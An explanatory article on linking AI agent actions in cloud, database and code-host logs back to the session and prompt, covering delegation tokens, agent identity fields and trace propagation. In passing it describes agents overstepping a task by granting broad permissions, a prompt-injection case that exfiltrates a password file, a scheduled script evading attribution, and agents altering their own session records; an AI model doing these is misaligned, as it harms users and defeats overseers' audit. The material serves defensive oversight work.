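# Tracing an AI agent's actions from system logs back to the prompt

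## What has to be linked, and why ordinary logs do not link it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands or querying databases, and carries them out through tools. Each system the agent touches keeps its own records of these actions, as it would for a human user. The prompt that started the agent is recorded elsewhere, or not at all. Tracing means linking the two sets of records, so that an investigator who starts from a changed permission or an odd query can identify the agent, the run in which it acted, and the person and prompt that started that run.

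*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of why an agent's actions need to be traceable. A company's agent looks up customer records, then writes an email and sends it for the person operating it. A day later, whoever received the message says that it gave away information it should not have. The company then needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue that most deployed agent systems cannot support a confident answer. This is a judgement from a position paper rather than a count, but it is easy to believe given how the records are produced.

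### How an agent acts

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual AI agent as a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. The framework and the loop together make up the harness, the program around the model. The model only produces output. A tool call is a structured request in that output to perform a named operation with given arguments. The harness performs the operation and returns the result to the model. An agent session is one continuous run of this loop on a task, and the session record stores its prompts, model outputs and tool calls.

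Some tools, such as a command shell, are on the same machine as the harness, while others belong to other systems. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach such tools and data, a client asks a server for its list of tools and then sends a `tools/call` request to use one. That request can contain as little as a tool name, a search term, the number 1 as its id, and the client program's name and version, as in a sample from the protocol's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release retired the session header used in earlier versions, so a server operator who grouped an agent's calls by that header now needs another way to do it.

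### An invented example

Ines, an engineer at an online shop, types a request to a coding agent at 09:12: "The nightly returns report fails with a permission error. Please fix it." (The shop, the people and every identifier here are made up.)

The agent finds that the report runs under a cloud role called `report-runner`. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program temporarily takes on. This role can read only one storage bucket, and the report now needs two. The agent edits the role's definition file to allow reading every bucket in the account, which fixes the report but also gives the role access to buckets the report doesn't need. It saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes to the code, and at 09:20 opens pull request 482, a proposal to merge the commit into the shared code. A colleague, Tomas, approves and merges it at 11:40.

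The merge starts the CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and deploy a change to software or infrastructure. At 11:46 the pipeline applies the new permissions. At 11:52 the agent, still in the same session, checks its repair by querying the customer table. The query goes through an MCP server that logs in to the database as `svc_reports`, a service account (an account for software to use) shared by the report, two dashboards and all the shop's agents.

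Several of the resulting records are entries in audit logs, and an audit log is a system's record of who did what to which resource and when. In the order in which the example produces them, the records are:

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | Identifier it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Harness | Ines's words, the time | Session `sess-71`, prompt `p-1` |
| Model output | Harness | The model's text and its tool calls | `sess-71`, `p-1` |
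| Tool call | Harness | Operation, arguments, result | `sess-71`, `p-1`, call `call-18` |
| Commit | Git, on the agent's machine | Changed lines, author name, time | Commit hash `c4e1` |
| API request to open the pull request | Harness sends it; either end may log it | Title, branch, Ines's credential | Request number from the code host |
| Audit log entry, code host | Code host | "Pull request opened", account, repository | Pull request 482, account `ines` |
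| Pipeline run | CI/CD system | Steps, their output, the commit it built | Run 9034, `c4e1` |
| Audit log entry, cloud | Cloud provider | Action, new permissions, role `deploy` | Request ID, event ID |
| Deployed change | Cloud provider, as current state | Permissions now in force | Role name `report-runner` |
| Database log entry | Database | Query text, account `svc_reports`, time | Database connection number |

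An API request is a message from one program to another, and it leaves a record only if the sender or the receiver keeps one.

### Where the chain breaks

`sess-71` appears only in the first three rows. The commit hash starts a second set of linked entries, from the commit through the pull request to the pipeline run. The cloud and database entries are not linked to either set. The code host's entry gives a person's name, but it is in one way the worst entry, because the agent used Ines's credential and so it looks as though she opened the pull request by hand.

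The cloud entry uses the real format of CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes the fields. An entry holds the time the request completed, the service and the action, the network address and client program, the parameters, and the identity that made the request. No field is meant for a prompt or an agent session. The called service generates the request ID and CloudTrail generates the event ID, so the caller has neither when it makes the call. The service also returns request identifiers in its response, and AWS recommends matching on those, but this works only if the caller kept them. In this case the caller was the shop's pipeline, which discarded them.

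The identity field does not show which agent run made a call. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, when a program has taken on a role, the entry gives the role and a session name. This "session" is the lifetime of a set of temporary credentials, not an agent session. An extra field, `sourceIdentity`, can carry the original user's identity, but only after an administrator configures it. AWS also describes how to map calls made under a role back to the outside caller that took on the role. At the shop, that caller is the pipeline, which uses the same session name for every run, so this entry leads an investigator only as far as the pipeline.

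The trail in the database log is even shorter. It ends at `svc_reports`, so the query could have come from the report, either dashboard or any agent.

Logging more events of the same kind will not help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy check needs a field that none of the relevant records holds, the check is undecidable however many events the system logs. They concede that the result is not deep, but it explains how a company can pay for a lot of log storage and still be unable to say who asked for a change.

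The agent's own records may also be incomplete. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ships with tracing off, and even with tracing on, it redacts prompt text and tool content by default. Common advice on what to log can also omit what is needed to link the agent's records to those of other systems. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends recording the user or agent ID, the model, timestamps, input, output, the model's reasoning, tool calls and more, but it does not ask for an identifier that the cloud or the database would also record. Without one, an investigator has to match records by timestamp and account name. The usual remedy is a trace identifier, a value copied into the records of every system that handles one piece of work.

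### Four questions

A full trace answers four questions, and a record that settles one of them may be silent on the rest.

1. Which agent acted? In the example it was the coding agent, and not one of the dashboards that share its database account. An agent identity, meaning an identifier and credential of the agent's own, would show this directly.
2. In which session? It was `sess-71`, which may be one of dozens that the same agent ran that day.
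3. On whose behalf? Ines's. She gave the agent its authority, a grant known as delegation. Tomas approved the change, which matters for other reasons, but the task was not his.
4. On which instruction? The obvious candidate is the sentence she typed at 09:12.

Cases are easy to find where a log identifies the agent that acted but not who it acted for. Claude Tag, a version of Anthropic's agent that people summon from a shared channel, works under the organisation's shared identity, so Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who tagged it, although the telemetry does include a session identifier. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started it.

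*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a sample record of an action, with separate fields for the actor and the party on whose behalf it acted. A trace identifier links all the records of one workflow, and a parent identifier points to the user interaction that motivated the action. The document is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It has no formal standing there, and its field names are placeholders, but it describes what a log entry would need to contain more clearly than most documents do.

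Even that parent identifier does not establish which instruction led to the action. Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the machine's password file and sent it to an outside server. A pointer from that last action to the user's request would be accurate but misleading as an explanation. Such a pointer is a structural link, a recorded connection between two events that does not by itself show that one caused the other. Causal attribution is the judgement of which input led the agent to act as it did, and it needs its own evidence. Ines asked for a working report, not for access to every bucket. Something else the agent read, perhaps an old comment in the code, may have suggested that access.

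### Why backward is harder than forward

Reading a session forward mostly means following a tree downward. In Claude Code's traces, each user prompt is a root, and the model requests and tool calls that follow are nested under it. When the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's calls are nested under the parent's tool call, so the whole delegation chain appears as one trace, according to Anthropic. Anthropic says its Cowork product also attaches a shared `prompt.id` to every event that a prompt triggers. Someone who opens `sess-71` can go to `call-18` and find "pull request 482" in the result, provided the harness kept it.

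Someone who starts from the database entry at 11:52 has no such pointer. Many sessions share one account, and the entry does not record which session sent the query, so the investigator has to infer it. AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, infers what caused an action on a single machine from three signals: whether the agent's process started the process that acted, whether the action fell within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether text from the response, such as a file name, appears in the action's arguments. They write that these signals together establish cause definitively.

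Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *AgentLoupe*, and their argument is stronger. Their counterexample is an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. After the agent exits, the operating system's scheduler, which the agent never started, runs the script, and the script connects to the attacker. The connection is not in the agent's process tree and happens long after the time window has closed. Matching text can suggest that two files are the same but cannot prove it. Older system-level tools can trace the file back to the agent's process but no further, because they record a whole session as one node and do not separate its exchanges with the model. Bao and colleagues attach labels to the files themselves, which recovered the link in two case studies, but they have not yet measured how often the labels are misleading.

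The shop's pipeline has the same problem, though with legitimate components. The cloud change came 2 hours and 26 minutes after the agent opened the pull request, and after a human had approved it. A process the agent did not start made the change on a different machine. Matching text helps here because the cloud entry contains the same permissions as the commit. But if two sessions had proposed the same edit that morning, an investigator could not tell them apart by the text.

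### Whose record counts for more

If the session record shows that the agent read forty rows of order numbers, but the database log shows a query for every column of the customer table, investigators should trust the database log. This is because, as Kühlewind and Birkholz write, a service's record reflects the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". They argue that an agent that records its own actions can produce useful telemetry, but cannot alone give a third party evidence that nobody can later deny. Their design treats the agent as untrusted from the start because its behaviour is being examined.

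Zheng and colleagues point out that logging inside the agent's framework is easy to bypass because it captures the tool call but not what the call sets off. A session record may accurately show that the agent ran a script successfully, but omit something the script did. If the agent also has shell access to the machine that stores its session record, it may be able to alter the record.

The affected system's log can also be missing or incomplete. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. A log can also record an action but omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged without its query or the data it returned, which they class as covered but not recoverable. CloudTrail omits a request's parameters when they exceed 100 KB in its standard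 format. Even a complete log of the shop's database would not contain Ines's prompt. An investigator can check the session record of the agent's actions against an independent record, but the session record is often the only evidence of what Ines asked and what else the agent read before it acted.

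## Giving the agent an identity that appears in the logs

The shop's coding agent opened a pull request as `ines` and queried the database as `svc_reports`, neither of which was its own name. A system logs the name on the credential sent with the request, so whoever chooses the agent's credential also decides what an investigator can later learn from the logs.

### Three credentials and the log lines they produce

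Here is the 11:52 query on the customer table as the MCP server in front of the database might log it, depending on which credential the agent presents:

```
11:52:07  query customers  user=ines                      Ines's own credential
11:52:07  query customers  user=svc_reports               a shared service account
11:52:07  query customers  user=ines  actor=coding-agent  delegation
```

Lending the agent Ines's credential takes almost no work, which is why people do it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern, including for agents that run on a user's own machine under the user's account. Like the entry for pull request 482, the resulting log line records that "user X did Y" when an agent did it (the wording is from Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*). Ines can't show that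 she didn't type the query. The agent also gets all of her access, and revoking the credential locks her out too.

A shared service account keeps the agent's work separate from Ines's and gives the shop only one credential to manage. But the log line then identifies neither the agent nor the person who gave it the task. If the account uses a fixed API key, the investigator can't rule out an outsider either, because, as NIST points out, anyone who has such a key can use it. A shared account makes it harder to find out who gave the task than if the agent had used Ines's credential, because then the investigator could at least start by asking her.

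Under delegation, the agent acts for Ines under its own identity, and the log can show both Ines and the agent. NIST favours this arrangement, with each agent's identifier, credentials and permissions tied to the user or system that operates it. It also takes the most work: someone has to register agents, issue and revoke their credentials, run a server that grants delegated access, and get the receiving systems to accept and log the result. Even then, the log line above doesn't identify the session or the instruction.

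Delegation records are also of little use to an investigator if the agent can bypass delegation. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that an agent may still have access to the user's own credentials or saved logins, and that a delegation record doesn't cover actions taken with them. If the shop gives its agent an identity but leaves Ines's code-host password on the same laptop, some of the agent's actions will still look like hers, so the shop also has to remove those credentials.

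### How token exchange works

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over the user's password. An authorization server issues the program a token, and the program presents the token to the service. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, signed lists of statements called claims. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, better known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade tokens it already has for a new one that records a delegation. At the shop it would work like this:

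1. Ines signs in, and the authorization server issues a token with her as its subject. The token can include a `may_act` claim that lists the coding agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The agent's platform obtains a separate token with the agent as its subject.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, with Ines's token as `subject_token` and the agent's as `actor_token`. It can also specify the service it wants to reach (`audience` or `resource`) and the permissions it needs (`scope`).
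4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Ines. It can use `may_act` for this.
5. The server returns a new token. In the standard's own examples, the new tokens last between a minute and an hour.
6. The harness attaches the new token to its request to the MCP server, which validates it and reads the claims.

Decoded, and without its expiry time and signature, the new token might look like this:

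```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "sub": "ines@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent"
  }
}
```

`iss` is the server that issued the token, and `aud` is the service the token is for. The outer `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent.

The `actor_token` in step 3 is optional. Without it, the server has no second party to record, so it can only issue a token with Ines in `sub` and no `act`. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, and the service that receives the token can't distinguish the agent from Ines. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new one identifies both parties. A vendor's claim to support RFC 8693 therefore doesn't guarantee that its tokens identify the agent, so someone should decode a real token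 and look for `act`.

Suppose the coding agent starts a sub-agent to check the repaired report. The sub-agent exchanges the token again, and the claims about the parties become:

```json
{
  "sub": "ines@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "report-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. Here `report-checker` made the request after `coding-agent` delegated the work to it, and the authority came from Ines.

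Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must ignore the nested actors, which are "informational only". The service therefore has little reason to check them, though they matter a great deal to an investigator. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the chain over several exchanges. Reece adds that, under the standard, not every receiving service can verify that the original user stayed the same throughout. If one company runs the only authorization server involved, it can check the chain against that server's records. A chain that crosses several companies is only a lead until an investigator confirms it with each company's records.

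### The receiving system has to log both parties

The MCP server needs to record `sub` and the whole `act` claim when the request arrives, because the token may not be available later. If the server validates the token above but logs only `sub`, the line reads `user=ines`, just as it would if the agent had used Ines's own credential.

Some authorization servers issue opaque tokens, which the receiving service can't read. The service then sends the token to the authorization server to look up its details, a step called introspection. The response can include `act`, which the service also has to save.

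The names can also be lost at the next system. The shop's MCP server logs in to the database as `svc_reports` whatever token it received, so the database log still doesn't name the agent or Ines. Only the MCP server's own log shows the agent, Ines and the query together. A field like `sourceIdentity` in Amazon's cloud can prevent this if the next system has one.

There is no common format for an agent's identity yet. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications define the components, including the `act` claim, but no consistent way to represent the actor across token types. Meanwhile, identity products have added their own fields.

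### What Auth0 and Microsoft Entra record

Auth0 is an identity provider, a service that signs users in and issues tokens for other companies' applications. When it issues a token for an agent, Auth0 adds an `agent_id` to the customer's log, or an `external_agent_id` if the customer has set one. It does this for token exchange on a user's behalf. It also does this for ordinary logins, token refreshes and software-only access, but only if the customer has linked the client application to an agent.

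The entry records that Auth0 issued a token, but not what the agent then did with it. For outside services, Auth0 offers Token Vault, which stores a user's Google or Salesforce tokens and gives them to the agent when it needs them. Auth0 concedes that this "does not fully solve the audit gap", since Salesforce may still log the agent's work as ordinary access by the user. An investigator has to match the retrieval of the token to the Salesforce entry, and Auth0 recommends using a trace identifier for this, such as the ID of the agent's run.

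Auth0 can also log approvals. Before a sensitive action, such as exporting a customer list, the agent requests permission and the user approves or refuses on a phone. If Ines approves the export, the log contains direct evidence that she authorised it, so nobody has to infer this from her account name. The approval is weaker evidence that she understood what she was approving. NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

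Microsoft Entra ID, a directory many organisations use for their accounts, has three kinds of agent entry and logs each under an older category. A blueprint is a template for agents and appears in the logs as an application. An agent identity is an account created from a blueprint and appears as a service principal, Entra's name for a software account. An agent's user account lets an agent act as a user and appears as a user. Someone who searches the logs for human activity will therefore find some agents in the results.

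The `agentType` field is meant to distinguish agents from ordinary accounts. According to Microsoft, its value is `notAgentic` for an ordinary account, `agenticAppInstance` for an agent identity and `agentIDuser` for an agent's user account. Another field, `blueprintId`, links an agent identity to its template. The sign-in log has a matching filter for agents.

However, a question-and-answer page from Microsoft says that audit logs don't distinguish agent identities by default, and advises administrators to look up each account's object ID to identify it. The page may predate the new field. When a program exports the logs, Microsoft's interface returns the value `agentIDuser` only if the request includes a particular header, so a script without that header fails to label the agents that are easiest to mistake for people. The safest course is to have an agent do something harmless and see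 what the log contains.

### Software, version and running instance

With either product, the shop could learn that its coding agent ran the query, but probably not that the query came from `sess-71`. Auth0 presents `agent_id` as a way to audit each agent, not each session. Microsoft describes an agent identity as a running instance, but creating one adds an account to the directory, so many sessions will share an account unless the organisation creates a new one for every run.

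McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a draft proposal, addresses this directly. An agent platform typically registers once with an authorization server, receives a single `client_id`, and runs all its sessions under it. To the services that receive its tokens, they all look like the same client. The draft keeps separate fields for the software, its version and the individual run:

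| What it identifies | Field in the draft | At the shop | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registered software | `client_id` | The coding agent | Find its owner, or shut down every session |
| Version and configuration | `agent_platform`, `agent_model` | Harness and model versions | Explain the behaviour, find other sessions at risk |
| One running instance | `agent_instance_id` | `sess-71` | Open the session record, or stop that session alone |

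An investigator who starts from a log entry first needs to identify the instance, the running copy of the agent that acted, because only the instance leads to the right session record and so to the prompt. Identifying the instance also helps with containment. In a post explaining the idea, McGuinness describes a company that knows its planning agent acted for Alice but not which copy did, so it can't tell whether to revoke one copy or disable the agent for everyone.

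The version fields become useful once the investigator has found the session, but they have limits. `agent_model` describes the main model configured when the platform vouched for the instance. The agent may send some operations to other models, and a token can remain valid after a model upgrade. The draft also has no field for the agent's standing instructions or list of tools, which can affect its behaviour as much as the model does, so the session record has to include them.

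In the draft, the platform's control plane (the service that starts and stops sessions) creates the instance identifier and signs a short-lived statement containing it. The agent's software presents this statement when it requests a token, and the authorization server then puts the identifier in `act`. In McGuinness's worked example, an agent updates a project tracker for Alice, and the tracker's audit record can show that Alice made the change through instance `sess-9f2c`, running version 7.3 of a model called atlas. A sub-agent gets its own identifier, and its parent's identifier stays in the chain, so a compromised agent can't hide by starting another one. If an agent runs without a user, its identifier goes in the outer `sub` and there may be no `act`, so the `sub` in a log is not always a person.

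The identifier is reliable only if the control plane assigns and tracks it correctly. McGuinness would forbid deriving it from the agent's cryptographic key, because platforms replace keys mid-session, which would make the same agent look like a different one. Reusing an old identifier ruins the audit trail, and giving one identifier to a pool of agents recreates the shared service account. The authorization server can't detect either mistake from the tokens alone.

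The shop couldn't buy this as a standard feature yet. The proposal is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it builds on McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), which a newer document has already replaced. The fields may change, but a company that builds its own agent platform can apply the distinction now.

### Where the standards work stands

According to IETF minutes from June 2026, the OAuth working group noted that an instance identifier is separate from a "class identifier" and asked whether the IETF's existing work on workload identity (the identity of running software) might be enough. The OAuth and workload identity groups discussed the subject again in a joint session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, recounts a discussion of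 the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers and says that people have not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one instance of it. One concrete form of the problem is deciding what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that contacts it.

Flanagan says that whether a service needs to identify the person behind an agent depends on the purpose. An agent can prove that it has authority to do something without revealing who gave it that authority. Identifiers meant for accountability could also let different services link one person's activities, such as looking for a new job or being treated for an illness.

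This is a good argument against sending `ines@shop.example` to every outside service, but a much weaker one against identifying the session. An outside service could log an identifier that lasts for one task, together with a pseudonym for the user, which RFC 8693 allows. Only the shop could then connect the entry to Ines. The drawback is that an outside investigator has to ask the shop, and the shop has to have kept the record.

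NIST has not settled the matter either. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a practice guide with working examples. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI"), offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. In its blog post, however, NIST says that credentials for short-lived agents should also be short-lived.

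### The model must not supply the identity

Suppose the shop takes a shortcut by adding a `requested_by` argument to its database tool and having the model fill it in. The model might copy the wrong name from earlier in the session, or follow a hidden instruction in a file and write `tomas`. The log would then contain a specific but false entry, which is worse than a blank one because it could mislead an investigator.

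The harness should attach a token from the identity provider to the request, outside anything the model writes, and keep the token hidden from the model. The receiving service should take the identity it logs from the validated token, and treat a name in the arguments as part of what the agent asked for. McGuinness's draft sets a similar rule for authorization servers, which must not add an agent instance to a delegation chain unless that instance presented signed evidence of its identity. The draft also ties each token to a key that the instance holds, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

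This protection is weaker when the agent runs on Ines's laptop. An agent with shell access may be able to read the key from the disk, and any program that obtains both the key and the current signed statement can pass as that session until they expire. McGuinness recommends hardware-backed key storage where the machine has it, and statements that expire quickly. Even so, the control plane can confirm only that it opened the session for someone logged in to Ines's account, not that her laptop was uncompromised. Anyone who steals her login can start new sessions in her name with valid identifiers, so the platform needs to log each session's creation as carefully as it logs the tokens it issues.

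## Recording the agent's session and passing its identifier to other systems

Even a perfect identity field in a log identifies, at most, the session `sess-71`. To learn what Ines typed, an investigator needs a stored record of that session. Most systems have no field for an agent session, so the harness also has to send them a trace identifier that appears in both their logs and the session record.

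### What a session record should hold

| Field | At the shop | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Session ID | `sess-71` | Groups everything from one run |
| Parent session, and the tool call that started this one | None for `sess-71`; for the sub-agent `report-checker`, `sess-71` and the call that launched it | Leads from a sub-agent back to a person's request |
| Prompt ID, full text, sender, time | `p-1`, Ines's sentence, 09:12 | Shows what someone asked for |
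| Tool-call ID, operation, arguments | `call-18`, open a pull request, title and branch | Shows what the model requested |
| Result | "Pull request 482" | Often includes the other system's own identifier |
| Attempt number and outcome | First attempt, succeeded | Explains duplicate entries |
| Model requested and model that answered | Usually the same | Finds other sessions with the same fault |
| Harness version, standing instructions, list of tools | As they stood at 09:12 | Helps explain the agent's behaviour |
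| Approvals | Who decided, when, and what the screen showed them | Separates what a person allowed from what the agent did alone |
| Trace ID | One for each prompt | Matches entries in other systems |
| Sequence number | 1, 2, 3 and so on | Puts events in order when timestamps tie |

The session record should include tool results, even though they're bulky, because they're often the only place where the harness receives an identifier assigned by another system, such as a pull request number or a cloud request ID. If the organization can't keep the full results, it should extract those identifiers before discarding the rest.

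One tool call can reach a server twice. If the connection breaks while an MCP server is responding, the client has to send the request again under a new request ID, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026). The server may already have done the work. An investigator who finds two identical database queries therefore needs the attempt number to tell whether the client retried or the model made a second call.

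The request ID is a poor substitute for a tool-call ID. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires it to differ only from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can use the number 2 many times in a day.

### OpenTelemetry's names for these fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Spans that belong to the same piece of work share a trace ID and form a tree. Part of the tree for Ines's prompt might look like this:

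```
invoke_agent coding-agent             gen_ai.conversation.id = sess-71
├── chat                              a request to the model
├── execute_tool edit_file            call-17
├── chat
├── execute_tool open_pull_request    call-18
└── execute_tool query_customers      call-23
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attribute names for the conversation ID (which can serve as the session ID), the agent's ID and version, the model that the harness requested, the model that answered, and the response ID. If messages are recorded, each tool call and its result share an ID, so an investigator can match them.

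The conventions make the input messages, output messages, standing instructions and tool definitions "Opt-In", and they warn that messages are likely to contain sensitive information. A vendor can therefore follow the conventions and export no prompts. The conversation ID may also be missing, because a tool has to supply it only when one is available. The attributes for running an agent don't cover approvals or the person who gave the task, so the shop would have to add its own.

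The names in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, still marked them "Development", and had not officially released them by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also said that existing tools should not switch to newer names by default, to avoid breaking users' dashboards and queries. Two agents in the same company can therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other. Storing the version of the conventions with each record makes these mismatches easier to fix.

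Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in systems on Microsoft's cloud, shows what a fairly complete record looks like in practice. It logs automatically, and Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine types of event, including model requests, tool calls, handoffs between agents, and a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action. An event for a tool call looks roughly like this, with the shared fields at the end:

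```
name           AgentToolExecution
EventType      ToolEnd
ToolName       SearchResource
ToolInput      {"resourceTypes": ["microsoft.resources/subscriptions"]}
ToolOutput     (the result)
SubAgentName   meta_agent
CallId         call_3DDMpLtz...
ThreadId       (the conversation)
TraceId        (one request within it)
ParentSpanId   (the operation that led to this one)
```

`CallId` pairs the start of the call with its end. `ThreadId` is the closest thing to a session ID. Every event also has `gen_ai.agent.id`, which identifies the installed agent and stays the same across conversations. Microsoft describes the result as a full audit trail "from user message to agent response", but none of the fields it documents holds the text of the user's message. The model events give the number of tokens (chunks of text) in the prompt, 29,828 in Microsoft's example, but not the prompt itself. An investigator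 can therefore reconstruct what the agent did in great detail, but has to look elsewhere to find out what someone asked it to do.

### What Claude Code and Cowork export

Claude Code can export three kinds of telemetry, each with its own setting: metrics, log events and traces. Metrics are counters, so they are of little use for tracing a single action. Log events record each prompt, model request, error and tool result, and traces arrange the same activity as a tree.

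If the shop switches on log events and changes nothing else, the event recorded when Ines submits her prompt includes the prompt's length, the session ID and her email address, according to *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Last9. The event includes the prompt's text only if someone has also set `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1`, according to Coralogix, another vendor. Panther, which sells security monitoring, documents a counter that orders the events within a session. With the defaults, an investigator could learn that Ines typed 68 characters at 09:12 and that seventeen tool calls followed, but not what she typed.

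Two more settings add the details and the content of tool calls to traces, but even these leave gaps. Anthropic lists them in some detail:

- A tool call that ends in an error produces no output record in the trace.
- Claude Code cuts off long values, by default at 60 KB, and marks them as truncated.
- If the agent reads an image or a PDF, the trace doesn't include what it read.
- If a web search moves to the background, the trace doesn't include the result that arrives later.

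The last two are a problem for anyone looking for a hidden instruction, because a PDF or a web page is a likely place to put one.

The complete standing instructions appear only in a more detailed tracing mode, which Anthropic has to enable for an organisation before it works in interactive sessions. An administrator should also set the basic telemetry switches centrally rather than leave them in a repository that the agent can edit. A repository's settings file can't turn telemetry on or redirect it, but it can turn a signal off unless a higher-priority setting already controls that signal.

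The `otlpContentCapture` setting controls how much content Cowork exports. Anthropic says that capturing user prompts also captures the model's text responses. Cowork has its own telemetry form in the administrator's console, and filling it in does not configure telemetry for Claude Code.

It makes sense for the shop to record prompts, tool arguments and results in full from the start, because it can't turn on logging for past sessions. It also makes sense to restrict who can read these records.

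### Taking a trace identifier apart

Trace Context is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for passing a trace identifier from one program to the next. The main value is called `traceparent`. The example in the MCP specification is:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Which version of the format this is |
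| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole piece of work |
| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The span that sent this request |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have kept its trace data |

The trace ID stays the same at every step, and the parent ID changes. When the shop's agent queries the customer table, the harness sends the MCP server a `traceparent` with the span of `call-23` as the parent. The server opens a span of its own. If it then calls another system, it sends the same trace ID with its own span as the parent:

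```
harness to MCP server       00-9f3c1b7ae24d4c5f8a60d1e75b2c9043-51d0c8e7a3f2b694-01
MCP server to next system   00-9f3c1b7ae24d4c5f8a60d1e75b2c9043-c27e40b915ad8f36-01
```

An investigator who finds `9f3c1b7a...` in the second system's log can search the session records for it to get `p-1` and `sess-71`. The number is random and contains nothing about Ines, so the investigator can't trace it back if the shop has lost the session record.

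A trace usually covers less than a session. Claude Code starts a new trace for each user prompt, so a session with ten prompts normally produces ten trace IDs. An investigator can therefore use the trace ID in a log entry to identify the specific prompt rather than just the session.

The flags need care because many companies store only a sample of their traces, since most are routine and storage costs money. Sampling works for finding slow web pages but not for an audit, which may need a trace the company discarded. The shop can keep every trace an agent starts, or have each system write the trace ID to its ordinary log, which isn't sampled.

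Trace Context also defines `tracestate`, for data specific to one monitoring vendor. A companion W3C standard defines `baggage`, which can carry any names and values. The shop could put `session=sess-71` in the baggage. Ines's email address doesn't belong there, since programs tend to forward baggage to every system they call, including those of other companies.

### How the identifier travels over HTTP and MCP

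Over HTTP, `traceparent` is a header, a line of information sent with a web request. When tracing is on, Claude Code adds this header to requests to MCP servers that it reaches over HTTP. It also puts the value in an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, for the shell commands it runs. A deployment script can then continue the same trace if it is written to read that variable.

By default, Claude Code sends `traceparent` only when it connects to Anthropic directly, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. If a company routes its model traffic through its own proxy, requests to MCP servers also lose the header, and shell commands lose the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable. The session's own trace still looks normal, so the company may not notice. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` restores both.

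When another program launches Claude Code non-interactively, Claude Code reads the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable and joins the caller's trace. Interactive sessions ignore the variable so that they don't join an unrelated job's trace. A script that passes the value to an agent it starts can therefore appear in the trace as the agent's parent.

MCP doesn't always run over HTTP. A server can also be a local program that exchanges messages with the client through standard input and output, where there are no headers. The July specification therefore reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in `_meta`, a part of each message meant for additional information. At the shop, the call could look like this:

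```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_customers",
    "arguments": { "limit": 40 },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-9f3c1b7ae24d4c5f8a60d1e75b2c9043-51d0c8e7a3f2b694-01"
    }
  }
}
```

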